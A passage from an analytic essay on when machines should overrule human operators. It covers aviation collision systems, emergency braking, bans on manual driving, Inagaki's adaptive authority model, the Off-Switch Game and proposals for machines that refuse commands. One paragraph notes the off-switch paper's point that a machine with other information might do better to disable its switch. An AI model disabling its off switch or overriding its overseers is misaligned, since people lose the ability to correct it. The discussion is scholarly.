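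Counting a recovery as a save means judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. This is fairly easy to believe when the pilot was unconscious, but even then the machine may not have acted alone. Popular Science reports two rescues over Nevada in which the pilots woke during the automatic pull-up and helped complete it. The count also leaves out any unnecessary or harmful recoveries. Still, the military has found the record persuasive, and the US Navy plans to install the system on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, as Aviation Week reports in *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

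The case is somewhat weaker for other aircraft. An F-16 has so much thrust that one manoeuvre, rolling level and pulling up, works almost everywhere. The FAA VAIL Project explains that airliners and small civil aircraft climb less well, so their systems must choose between climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right. Engineers must then trust the computer to pick the right escape as well as the right moment.

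### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft equipped with TCAS, an automatic collision-avoidance system, were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. One was a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people, many of them schoolchildren going on holiday to Spain, and the other was a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots.

Skyguide, the Swiss company responsible for that airspace, had one controller working in Zurich while his colleague rested. He was covering two workstations and guiding a delayed airliner towards another airport. He had no visual alert of the conflict because technicians were working on the radar system, and they had also disconnected the main telephone line. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call him, but could not get through.

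The controller noticed the two aircraft 43 seconds before they collided and told the Tupolev to descend. About seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's pilots followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew discussed the contradiction, but the controller repeated his instruction more urgently, and they kept descending. He did not know what TCAS had told either crew, because its advice did not appear on his screen. The 757's crew reported their descent by radio, but he was busy with a third airliner and did not notice the report. The aircraft collided just below 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

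The German investigators found that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had manoeuvred against the TCAS advice. They also blamed Skyguide for tolerating a single controller at night, and aviation authorities for incomplete and partly contradictory rules. The Tupolev's manual described TCAS as an additional aid and treated obeying the controller as more important, so the crew had a defensible reason for what they did.

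A similar conflict had already occurred in January 2001, when a controller in Japan mixed up two airliners and told one to descend while its TCAS was issuing a climb command. The captain followed the controller, and the two aircraft passed dangerously close.

In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

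Either source of instructions would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The controller had told only the Tupolev to move, so the 757 would have stayed safely above it. The danger came from one crew following the controller while the other followed TCAS. Inagaki points out that disobeying TCAS is especially risky because it coordinates its advice between the aircraft, so the other crew is already moving on the assumption that both will comply. TCAS also measures the distance between the aircraft directly and updates faster than a controller's radar, so it was the better choice for the last few seconds.

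The rule gave TCAS priority over the air traffic controller, but pilots still flew the manoeuvre by hand. Since 2009, Airbus has offered an autopilot that flies the manoeuvre itself, though the pilot can disconnect it.

### Emergency braking and train protection

Drivers cannot train for emergencies as pilots do, and their passengers and nearby pedestrians depend on how quickly they brake. In *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (2017), Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, compared police-reported crash rates in 22 states for cars with and without these systems. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than cars with neither system, and cars that also braked by themselves did so 50% less often.

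In 2025 the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers and the US government pool their data, published a much larger study, covering about 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states. The researchers compared cars with and without automatic braking, using crashes that braking could not have prevented to adjust for differences in how much the two groups were driven. The system cut collisions with the vehicle ahead by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017, and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023.

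The benefit for pedestrians is less certain. The 2025 study found a 9% reduction in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. Cicchino's *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022) found a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes, but the two studies defined the crashes differently. Cicchino found no clear benefit on unlit roads at night, where drivers are also likely to see pedestrians late and most need help.

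None of these studies assigned the technology at random, so careful buyers or other improvements in newer cars may explain part of the effect. Crash records also miss most needless braking because they include it only when it causes a crash. But the difference in effect between warnings and automatic braking is large, as one would expect if many drivers react too late.

Most cars let the driver cancel emergency braking by steering away or pressing hard on the accelerator. The studies therefore support a system that brakes first but lets the driver override it. They provide little evidence on whether braking that the driver could not cancel would save more lives.

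Railways have accepted a stricter form of machine authority with less argument. Automatic train protection calculates the maximum speed at which a train can still stop before a red signal or slow down for a curve. If the driver exceeds that speed and ignores the warning, the system applies the brakes, and the driver cannot simply release them. In 2008 a commuter train driver near Los Angeles who had been texting passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks, Congress required automatic protection on many US lines, and the railways finished installing it in 2020. The case for a hard limit is unusually good here because the train can't swerve, the signal already shows whether it may proceed, and stopping is nearly always safe.

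### Should people still be allowed to drive?

Emergency braking overrules a driver for a few seconds. In *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017), Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argue that the law should forbid humans to drive once driverless cars pose less risk to other people than human drivers do. They also argue that it would be wrong to sell driverless cars while they are more dangerous than human drivers.

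In *When Human Beings Are Like Drunk Robots* (2017), Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard ask us to imagine a robot that drives as badly as a drunk person. Nobody would allow a company to put it on the road if a much safer one were available. Sober human drivers may one day be about as much worse than the best machines as that robot is than a sober driver today. If we ban drunk driving because it exposes others to a danger the driver could easily avoid, we seem to have the same reason to ban manual driving. In *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?* (2020), Julian Müller and Jan Gogoll also treat manual driving as a question of how much risk people may impose on each other.

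The argument depends on danger to other people, so it does not assume that the state should protect drivers from themselves. It also applies to careful drivers, since they can still be much slower than a machine.

One objection is that people value driving for its own sake, and for the freedom to go where they like without a company's permission. A free society lets people impose some risk on each other to live as they choose. It allows heavy cars and learner drivers, although forbidding them would save lives.

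Sparrow and Howard's side can reply that nobody has a right to enjoy a hobby that endangers strangers, and that enthusiasts could still drive on private tracks. This reply works well if manual driving turns out to be many times more dangerous than automated driving, but less well if the difference is modest. The law allows some activities that are riskier than the safest alternative, but it bans drunk driving because the added danger is large and people give up little by staying sober or taking a taxi. The comparison with drunk driving therefore holds only if manual driving is much more dangerous and people have an affordable, convenient substitute for it.

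A ban could also be unfair to people who can't get driverless transport. Driverless cars may remain expensive, and driverless taxis may serve rich cities long before they reach villages. A nurse who works nights in a rural area and owns an old car might lose her job, while a wealthier commuter would barely notice the ban. Subsidies, public transport or a long transition would reduce this problem, and governments could begin with places where the alternatives already work. Supporters can add that poor people also suffer from dangerous driving, often as pedestrians, but that is a reason for governments to spread the technology fairly before they impose a ban.

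Even if driverless cars were much safer than human drivers on average, the machine could still be wrong in a particular disagreement with a driver. Someone can accept everything Sparrow and Howard claim about average risk and still want a way to stop a driverless car that is heading into a flooded road. People who reject a ban on human driving can also accept automatic emergency braking with little loss of liberty, because hardly any driver wants to hit the car in front.

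## The case for moving authority with the situation

Inagaki uses the term situation-adaptive autonomy for shifting final authority between operator and machine as conditions change. The idea dates to a 1974 US Air Force project at the University of Illinois on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. Inagaki recounts that the researchers found situations in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. Engineers at the time usually listed what people and machines each did better and assigned tasks accordingly. William Rouse, an early researcher on the idea, asked why a task should belong to only one of them when either could often do it acceptably.

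Rouse also saw a problem with letting only the operator call for help, because people need help most when they have the least attention to spare for requesting and supervising it. If they had that attention, they could probably manage alone. But a machine with permanent authority would also prevail on the many occasions when the operator has plenty of time and knows more.

### An engine alert during takeoff

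Inagaki's main example is an engine failure while an airliner is accelerating along the runway. The crew's decision depends on V1, the highest speed at which they can begin to stop safely. They abandon the takeoff if an engine fails below V1, but if it fails at V1 or above, they take off anyway and make an emergency landing. V1 varies from flight to flight with factors such as the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather.

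The rule is simple, but close to V1 the pilot has only one or two seconds to apply it. In that time she must notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether it justifies stopping, and start pulling back the throttles. In a 2000 paper on the problem, Inagaki noted that every year some crews wrongly abandoned a takeoff and ran off the end of the runway.

Inagaki's model makes three main assumptions. The sensor that detects engine failure can give a false alert. The pilot can misjudge the situation, because a burst tyre or a bird strike may produce similar symptoms, and she may hesitate because she can't tell whether the alert is true. Wrong and late decisions cause losses that vary with the circumstances. He then compared the expected loss after an alert (the average loss, weighted by how likely each outcome is) when the pilot has authority and when the computer does.

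A mathematical proof shows that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. Far below V1, the pilot should have authority. Just below V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the circumstances. These conclusions depend on the proof's assumptions about pilots and sensors.

In experiments with Takae and Moray in 1999, Inagaki found that better cockpit displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as trading authority did. The pilot has to interpret the usual message, "Engine failure", because it means stop before V1 and go after it. Inagaki had therefore proposed adding "Go" or "Abort" to the display, and had proved that the pilot could keep authority throughout only if the display supported the decision directly in this way.

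### A simplified calculation

A calculation much simpler than Inagaki's, using invented numbers, illustrates why authority should move with the situation. Suppose an alert sounds before V1. The computer would stop the aircraft at once, even if the alert is false. The pilot always recognises a false alert and continues the takeoff, but sometimes reacts late to a true one.

Let *p* be the probability that the alert is true, *F* the loss from a needless stop, *D* the loss from a late stop, and *e* the probability that the pilot is late when the alert is true.

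1. The computer makes a mistake only when the alert is false, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*.
2. The pilot makes a mistake only when the alert is true and she is late, so her expected cost is *peD*.
3. The computer does better when *peD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when *e* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*/(*pD*).

| | Well below V1 | Close to V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the alert is true, *p* | 0.9 | 0.9 |
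| Cost of a needless stop, *F* | 1 | 5 |
| Cost of a late stop, *D* | 0.5 | 50 |
| The computer does better if the pilot is late more often than | 22% of the time | 1.1% of the time |

At low speed, a late stop does little harm because plenty of runway remains, so the pilot can be late about one time in five and still be the better choice to decide. Close to V1, a needless stop is five times as harmful as at low speed, since braking hard from high speed is itself risky. But a late stop is a hundred times as harmful, because the aircraft may run off the runway. A pilot who is late 5% of the time should therefore make the decision at low speed but not close to V1.

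The result also depends on how reliable the alert is. If only half of all alerts were true, the limit close to V1 would rise from 1.1% to 10%. Well below V1 it would rise to 200%, which is impossible, so the pilot should always decide there. But the calculation favors the pilot by assuming that false alerts never fool her. If they fooled her half the time, both limits in the table would fall by half.

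### Who should start the handover

The takeoff model assumes that a computer can take over when a certain condition is met. Inagaki distinguishes three kinds of condition. The simplest is an event, such as the predicted collision with the ground that triggers automatic recovery in an F-16. The second is a measurement of the operator's workload, perhaps from heart rate or pupil size. The third is a prediction, based on a model of how people perform, that the operator is about to be overloaded.

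Events are the easiest trigger to detect, but the same event may overwhelm one operator and barely trouble another. Measurements adapt to the individual, but some operators dislike constant monitoring, and a drop in performance may be measured only after help was needed. A good enough predictive model could avoid that delay, but such a model is hard to build. Inagaki and Sheridan nevertheless argue that cars need handovers started by the machine, based on its interpretation of both the traffic and the driver's behaviour.

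Laboratory studies give some support to each side. Inagaki reports that in 1991 Hancock and colleagues gave people several tasks at once and found that they managed resources more efficiently if they chose when to automate one of the other tasks. In 1993, Hilburn and colleagues found a slight disadvantage when the computer started the automation. But in 1994, Harris and colleagues found that leaving the choice to people could be less helpful when workload changed suddenly. They had also found that tired people were less likely to switch on automation when they were supposed to use it. Laboratory results don't establish how an airline crew would behave, but the findings by Harris and colleagues fit Rouse's worry that people may fail to ask for help when they need it.

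Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki used a computer simulation of a nuclear emergency to compare levels 5, 6 and 7 on the ten-level scale. The emergency was a burst tube in a steam generator, a standard failure in reactor safety studies. Level 6, where the computer acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time, finished the job fastest on average. Level 7, where the computer acts and then reports, put the least mental load on the operator. The best arrangement therefore depends on what designers want from a handover, such as speed or a lighter load on the operator.

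### When a machine should defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper on artificial intelligence, models when a machine would have a reason to let a person switch it off. The model also helps to explain when a machine should let an operator decide.

In the game, the machine is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*. It is trying to do what is best for her, but it has only probabilities for the possible values of *U*. It can act immediately, propose the action and wait for her decision, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. If it waits, she can allow the action or switch the machine off.

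The gain from waiting is

E[*q*(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E means the average weighted by probability, and *q*(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*. The first term is the value of letting her decide. The second is the best the machine can do without her, which is to act if the action has positive value on average and otherwise switch off.

If the human always allows good actions and blocks bad ones, waiting for her decision never makes the expected result worse. It makes the expected result better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, because the machine can learn from her refusal that the action would have done harm.

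Real people make mistakes, so suppose an action is worth either 10 or −30, and the human makes the wrong choice with the same probability *h* in both cases.

| | Bad case has probability 0.2 | Bad case has probability 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of acting at once | 2 | 9.2 |
| Value of deferring | 8 − 14*h* | 9.8 − 10.4*h* |
| Deferring pays if the human errs less than | 43% of the time | 5.8% of the time |

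Even a human with mediocre judgment is worth consulting when an action is fairly likely to be bad. But when the machine is nearly certain that the action is good, the human will have few chances to prevent a disaster and many to block a good action by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of an automated car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

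They also model a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Suppose she blocks the good action 27% of the time but allows the harmful one only 5% of the time. Waiting for her decision then improves the expected result by about 3.5 when the bad case has a probability of 0.2, but worsens it by about 2.1 when the probability is 0.02. In the second case, harmful actions are so rare that the loss from the good actions she blocks is greater than the harm she prevents.

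All this depends on the machine's probabilities being right. Suppose the bad case has a probability of 0.2, but the machine puts it at 0.02, and the human errs 20% of the time. The machine will act without asking because it expects acting to be worth more than deferring. Acting is really worth only 2, while deferring would have been worth 5.2. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX was far simpler than the machine in this game, but it had a similar weakness because it made no allowance for a wrong sensor reading. Making a machine less certain doesn't completely solve the problem, because a machine that underestimates its own knowledge will keep asking when it should act.

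Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, extended the model to a machine that uses a person's past choices to learn what she wants. They assumed that some of those choices are mistaken because she has trouble telling similar options apart. Deferring to such a person is never the machine's best option if it is certain what she wants, and may or may not be best if it is uncertain.

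They tested this in 1,000 simulations, giving the machine 30 imperfect choices to learn from each time. A version that kept only its best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred, while versions that also tracked how wrong the estimate might be sometimes did.

Benavoli and colleagues also considered a penalty for communicating with the person, which the original game leaves out. This matters in vehicles, where asking takes time. If the penalty for waiting is 3 in the first example above, deferring is worthwhile only when the human errs less than 21% of the time, instead of 43%. In the second example, even a perfect human isn't worth asking if the penalty is more than 0.6. As an aircraft approaches V1, the penalty grows and a hurried pilot probably makes more mistakes, so the game supports the same shift towards the computer as Inagaki's model.

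The game still models only one decision with one human, whose choice is the machine's only new source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might do better to disable the switch, gather more information and then decide. The game also counts only the value to the person holding the switch, but an airliner carries passengers whose interests may differ from the pilot's.

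### Who bears the risk

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) think a machine should sometimes refuse a command, but must give its reasons, and that the user should be able to overrule some refusals. They propose deciding who may override the machine partly by asking who would be hurt. A person can consent to a danger to herself, but workers near an industrial robot can't consent to a danger its operator creates for them, so the operator shouldn't be able to force the robot to continue.

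| Why the machine refuses | May the user override it? |
|---|---|
| It cannot do the task | No |
| The command endangers the user | Yes |
| The command endangers the surroundings, including other people | No |
| The command endangers the machine | In an emergency |
| The command is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The command is inefficient | In an emergency |

To force the machine to comply, the user would have to show that she has permission to do so and accept liability for the result. If the machine objects on ethical or legal grounds, the two would first have to discuss the objection. This process suits slow disagreements, such as a passenger asking a robot taxi to leave the road and risk damaging the vehicle, but it would be useless in the last two seconds before a crash.

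The table is an untested proposal, and its rows don't always fit the principle. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails because doing so is immoral. The table lets the user overrule an ethical objection, even though the people who would receive the emails haven't consented. The paper is also inconsistent about danger to the user. Slavkovik and colleagues say that a blind owner should have no power to overrule a robot guide dog that refuses to lead her into the road because a driver is running a red light. Their table would let her, since she is the one in danger. Perhaps the difference is that she can't see the car, so her command doesn't amount to accepting the risk. If so, consent requires knowing about the danger as well as being the person exposed to it.

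Suppose a driver wants to take a flooded road and her car refuses. If she is alone and knows how deep the water is, then under the table she may override it, at least if she puts no rescuers at risk. If her young children are in the back, they share the danger but aren't giving the command and can't meaningfully consent. The principle therefore seems to group them with the nearby workers, which means she loses the right to override. Adult passengers are harder to place, because they agreed to let her drive but not necessarily to cross a flood.

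Applied strictly, this reasoning would take away most operators' power to override, because pilots usually carry passengers and drivers nearly always share the road with other people. A captain alone on a ferry flight could overrule the aircraft, but would lose that power once passengers boarded.

The rule also assumes the machine is right about the danger. Suppose the driver wants to cross the water because a wildfire is approaching from behind, and the car's sensors haven't detected it. Her children are in danger whether she crosses or stays. They can't consent, which is a good reason to protect them, but it doesn't show whether she or the car has the better plan. A sensible rule would also have to depend on which of them has better information, as Inagaki's model does.

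### Agreeing in advance

Some of these difficulties would disappear if people could agree to an override before the emergency. Inagaki argues that if an operator has approved life-saving actions in advance, a machine may take them without a further order. While calm and well informed, a pilot might reasonably agree that a computer should land the aircraft if she passes out.

Garmin's Autoland system, introduced in 2019, is designed for that emergency. It chooses a suitable airport, flies there, lands, and broadcasts messages to air traffic control. The first reported use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) quotes the aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as saying the cabin rapidly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet after leaving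 Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland then engaged automatically because cabin pressure had fallen below a safe level, and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

The system automatically radioed "pilot incapacitation", but neither pilot was incapacitated. According to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), the operator said the crew left the system engaged because of the "complexity" of the situation and were ready to take back control if it malfunctioned. This account of the crew's reasoning comes only from their employer. Garmin confirmed that this was the first use of Autoland from start to finish in a real emergency. The FAA confirmed that the system had activated after the pilot lost contact with controllers, and said it was investigating.

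Ryan, in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, agrees with the operator that the system engaged by itself, although his headline could suggest that the pilots switched it on. The crew decided to leave it on, and Ryan reports that the operator called this choice "conservative judgment".

This can reasonably be treated as an example of consent in advance, with some reservations. King Air Magazine reports that a workshop installed Autoland in the 1984 aircraft only in February 2025, so someone had recently chosen to add it. But the person who orders a safety system may not be the person flying when it acts. The pilots also consented during the flight by not taking back control. So most of the time, the machine was flying with the permission of two conscious people, who could withdraw it.

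The landing therefore provides little evidence about what should happen when an operator objects. Autoland was built mainly for emergencies in which the pilot is unconscious and can't object, and in this case the pilots agreed. A harder case would be a pilot who is confused by lack of oxygen, believes she is fine, and tries to switch the system off. Respecting her advance consent might then mean ignoring her present command. But a pilot who tries to switch the system off may also be alert and have noticed a fault in it, so the computer would need a reliable way to distinguish the two situations.

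Agreement in advance is also limited by what people understand when they give it. Garmin warns that Autoland doesn't work if the aircraft has mechanical problems, runs out of fuel or can't move its flight controls freely. A professional pilot can learn these limits in training. Someone who borrows a car with automatic steering may not know that the feature exists, so it's hard to say that she has agreed to let it overrule her. Passengers usually have even less chance to agree.

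### Surprises when control moves

Authority that moves with the situation is harder to keep track of than fixed authority, which Inagaki admits is a serious drawback. If a computer takes over under one condition but not under another that looks almost the same, the operator may mistake one for the other. She may then expect help that doesn't come, or meet unexpected resistance.

Inagaki illustrates this with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. Suppose another car cuts into the gap. The driver assumes the system has detected the new car and waits for it to brake, but the system is still following the original car, so neither the driver nor the system brakes. Inagaki recommends that designers list every combination of which car the system is following and which car the driver thinks it is following, and work out how each mismatch could cause a crash.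 Designers could use the same method for authority, by comparing who is in charge with who the operator thinks is in charge.

Pilots testing an aircraft can also lose track of what its automation is doing. In 1994, an Airbus A330 crashed at Toulouse during a test of how its autopilot handled the loss of an engine. The autopilot had calculated its climb with both engines running. Eight seconds after takeoff, the crew reduced one engine to idle, and at about the same moment the autopilot entered a mode for levelling off at a chosen altitude. The pilots didn't notice the change. The autopilot kept raising the nose to maintain a climb rate the aircraft could no longer achieve, and that mode didn't limit how far the nose could rise. The captain disconnected the autopilot too late to recover.

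Announcing a takeover as it happens, as level 6.5 on the scale requires, would help with some surprises. But operators need time to understand an announcement, and a pilot near V1 has almost none. Frequent changes of control can cause trouble even when the operator knows about them. Scallen, Hancock and Duley switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and found that very short cycles disrupted people's performance. Designers could reduce this problem by making the machine keep control for a minimum time after taking it, but this would also delay the operator's return to control.

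There is a good argument for accepting a slightly worse rule if operators can predict it. If the computer always decided above a fixed speed, authority would sometimes go to the wrong party, but a crew could learn the rule before the flight. A rule that also depended on the computer's estimate of whether the pilot was hesitating might assign authority better on average, but the pilot could not be sure in advance who would decide.

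### Who sets the conditions

Trading authority between operator and machine still requires someone to write the rule that moves it. If a computer takes over whenever it detects a certain event, the person who chose that event has already decided when the operator loses authority. If the computer instead judges whether the operator is coping, it has a kind of authority even while she is in control. Inagaki recognises that computers can fail and that operators may have to monitor the one that decides on handovers, on top of their other work.

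Even with a more sophisticated computer, someone must decide which considerations count and how much weight to give the driver's choice against a given risk of injury. This applies to the ethical reasoning system proposed in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle* (Narayanan, 2019), which could work out when a car is morally justified in taking over from its driver. The system uses fuzzy logic, a method for reasoning with partial or inexact information, so that the car can weigh considerations by degree and not rely only on fixed prohibitions. Slavkovik and colleagues suggest that machines could learn which commands to examine and perhaps refuse. That could make the rule harder for an operator to know in advance.

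Inagaki argues that general principles can't settle who should have authority, and that engineers need models, simulations and experiments. He is right that these can reveal when a principle leads to bad results. But someone must also assign values to the harms being compared. In the simplified takeoff example, a late stop close to V1 has a harm score of 50. This sets the limit on how often a pilot can be late at 1.1%, so a pilot who is late 5% of the time loses authority. If the score were 5, the limit would be 11%, and she would keep it. Test flights could measure how often she is late, but they couldn't determine how many needless stops passengers should accept to avoid one overrun.

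## The case for settling the question by public rule in advance

Deciding how many needless stops are worth one avoided overrun means weighing one person's risk against another's. Suppose a carmaker sets its emergency brake to act earlier. The car will hit fewer pedestrians, but it will also brake for more shadows and parked vans, which endangers its occupants and the driver behind. The car's own driver is one of the people at risk, so she isn't impartial, and the carmaker has a reason to please her because she is its customer. The pedestrian and the driver behind have no say. Supporters of a public rule conclude that a body answerable to all of them should set the threshold, or at least the principle behind it, and publish it beforehand.

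This view concerns who writes the rule and leaves open whom the rule should favour. A public body could decide that operators always have the last word. Aviation already has a public rule under which pilots follow TCAS over the air traffic controller when the two conflict.

*Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (Himmelreich, 2020) uses left turns across oncoming traffic to explain why automation makes the choice a public matter. One driver's turn carries a negligible risk, but a company programming a large fleet has to add those risks up. If one turn in ten million injured someone, a fleet making a hundred million turns a year would injure about ten people. Similarly, an engineer who sets the brakes to act late creates the danger of a late-braking driver in every car sold.

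The company can't make this choice on engineering grounds alone. A letter in *How Driverless Cars Think*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a car surrounded by speeding traffic, where the safest course may be to break the law. The developer has to decide whether safety or legality comes first, and the letter calls for public debate about what developers should have to disclose about such decisions.

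### Two manoeuvres

Suppose a car must choose between two manoeuvres, and everyone agrees on the risk of serious harm in each.

| | Manoeuvre A | Manoeuvre B |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 3% | 0% |
| Pedestrian's risk | 3% | 5% |
| Total risk | 6% | 5% |
| Highest risk to one person | 3% | 5% |

A rule that minimises total risk selects B, while one that protects whoever is worst off selects A, because nobody then faces more than a 3% risk. In 1,000 encounters like this, A would seriously harm about 60 people, half of them pedestrians, and B would seriously harm about 50, all pedestrians. Choosing between the rules means deciding whether ten fewer injuries justify placing all the risk on people outside the car.

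A carmaker that cared only about its customers would also choose B, and could truthfully say that B minimises total harm. An outsider watching the car couldn't tell which principle it was following. A third manoeuvre, with a 4% risk for the passenger and none for the pedestrian, would reveal the difference. A car designed to minimise total risk would take the third manoeuvre, one designed to protect the worst-off person would still take A, and one designed to protect only its passenger would still take B. This is a good reason to ask carmakers for the principle as well as the injury statistics.

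### Building the principles into a car

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) turned several such principles into working software in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their planner steers a car with no human driver, so it overrules nobody, but a system that overrules a driver to protect other people would need much the same calculation.

At each time step, the planner works as follows.

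1. It generates many possible trajectories, each a path with a speed at every point.
2. It estimates the risk that each trajectory creates for every road user nearby, including the car's own occupants.
3. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity, partly by whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk.
4. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the best level available, carries out the cheapest, and starts again.

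Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the speeds and masses involved, the angle of impact and the part of the vehicle hit. The researchers fitted this scale to US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. They left out age, gender and damage to property.

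The maximum acceptable risk works as a threshold. In the paper's example, a car behind a cyclist must stay there if overtaking would exceed the maximum, however much time it loses. It may exceed the maximum only when every option would, and from then on the planner bases its choice on risk alone, not comfort or travel time. The maximum has to be above zero, because otherwise the car could never move.

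Below the maximum, the planner weighs risk against comfort and progress. The risk part of the cost combines four principles.

| Principle | What the planner counts | Its choice between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | The average risk across all road users | B |
| Equality | The average difference in risk between pairs of road users | A |
| Worst harm | The most severe harm anyone might suffer, however unlikely | Neither, if the possible injuries are equally severe |
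| Responsibility | Less of a person's risk, if that person helped to create the danger | Depends on who created the danger |

Geisslinger and colleagues describe the worst-harm term as giving priority to the worst-off, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls. But the term depends only on how badly someone could be hurt, so it is the same for a 3% risk and a 5% risk of the same injury. Protecting the worst-off person in the earlier sense, by keeping the highest individual risk low, would require a different formula. Two regulators could therefore both write "protect the worst-off" into law and get cars that behave differently.

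The weights matter as much as the principles. Under the planner's formulas, where lower scores are better, A scores 3 for total risk and 0 for equality, while B scores 2.5 and 5. If the two terms count equally, A wins with a total of 3 against B's 7.5. B wins only if total risk counts more than ten times as much as equality.

Responsibility can also reverse a choice. Suppose B exposed the pedestrian to a 7% risk, making its total higher than A's 6%. If she had stepped out against a red light and the planner counted only half her risk, the totals would become 4.5% for A and 3.5% for B, and the planner would prefer B. The researchers include this term partly to discourage people from jumping in front of cars that they know will stop. They never let it cancel a person's risk entirely, and they always assign motor vehicles a little responsibility, even when they are driven well, because heavy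 vehicles create most of the danger. They also concede that a car can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger.

They tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Because most risks were close to zero, they focused on the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk made everyone safer than the standard one did. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner shifted some risk to the car's occupants, but the risk to pedestrians and cyclists fell by more than the occupants' risk rose. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the occupants, because a collision hurts them more.

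The crashes in the simulation gave a weaker result. Total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The simulated road users also followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the test left out the responsibility term.

The experiment shows that software can follow an explicit principle about who bears risk, but not which principle is right. The researchers gave the principles equal weight only as an example and proposed no figure for the maximum acceptable risk. They think the weights and the maximum should come from a social consensus, and expect them to vary between countries and perhaps individuals. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between different road users' perspectives when minimising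 risk, so someone still has to choose the perspective.

### What the German and European reports recommended

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed fourteen people, including lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and two car company executives, to draw up ethical guidelines for automated driving. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) recommended that guidance for programming automated cars be as transparent as possible, communicated to the public, and reviewed by a suitably qualified independent body. It also wanted a public agency to collect lessons from accidents.

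The German commission was more reluctant to let machines overrule drivers. It argued that autonomy includes the freedom to make unreasonable decisions, such as driving more aggressively or exceeding an advisory speed limit, and that "there is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom". It said any restriction should come from a democratic process that weighs safety against basic rights. It made an exception for emergencies when there is no time to hand control to the driver. The vehicle should then keep control until it reaches a state of minimal risk.

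The commission accepted systems that warn tired drivers, but objected to a car that refuses to start until the driver has taken a break. It compared such a car to a care robot that forces patients to take their medicine. The comparison is weak, because a patient who skips a pill mainly endangers himself, while a driver who falls asleep may kill someone else. The commission worried a great deal about risk to others elsewhere in its report, so it had good reason to treat the two cases differently.

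The commission prohibited any distinction by age, gender or physical or mental condition in dividing risk between people. It also refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several. Yet it thought that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries could be justified if this lowered everyone's risk equally. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. The members couldn't agree about cases where several people are already in immediate danger and the car can save only some of them.

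The commission doubted that anyone could program a car for true dilemmas. In its example, a car on a hillside road detects children playing ahead and can avoid hitting them only by going over the cliff. A human driver could choose to risk his own life, but in an automated car a programmer would already have made that choice for him. The Technical University of Munich's interview with commission member Christoph Lütge, *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, is headed "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". The commission also worried about governments making such choices, because it feared a state that prescribes the "correct" ethical choice.

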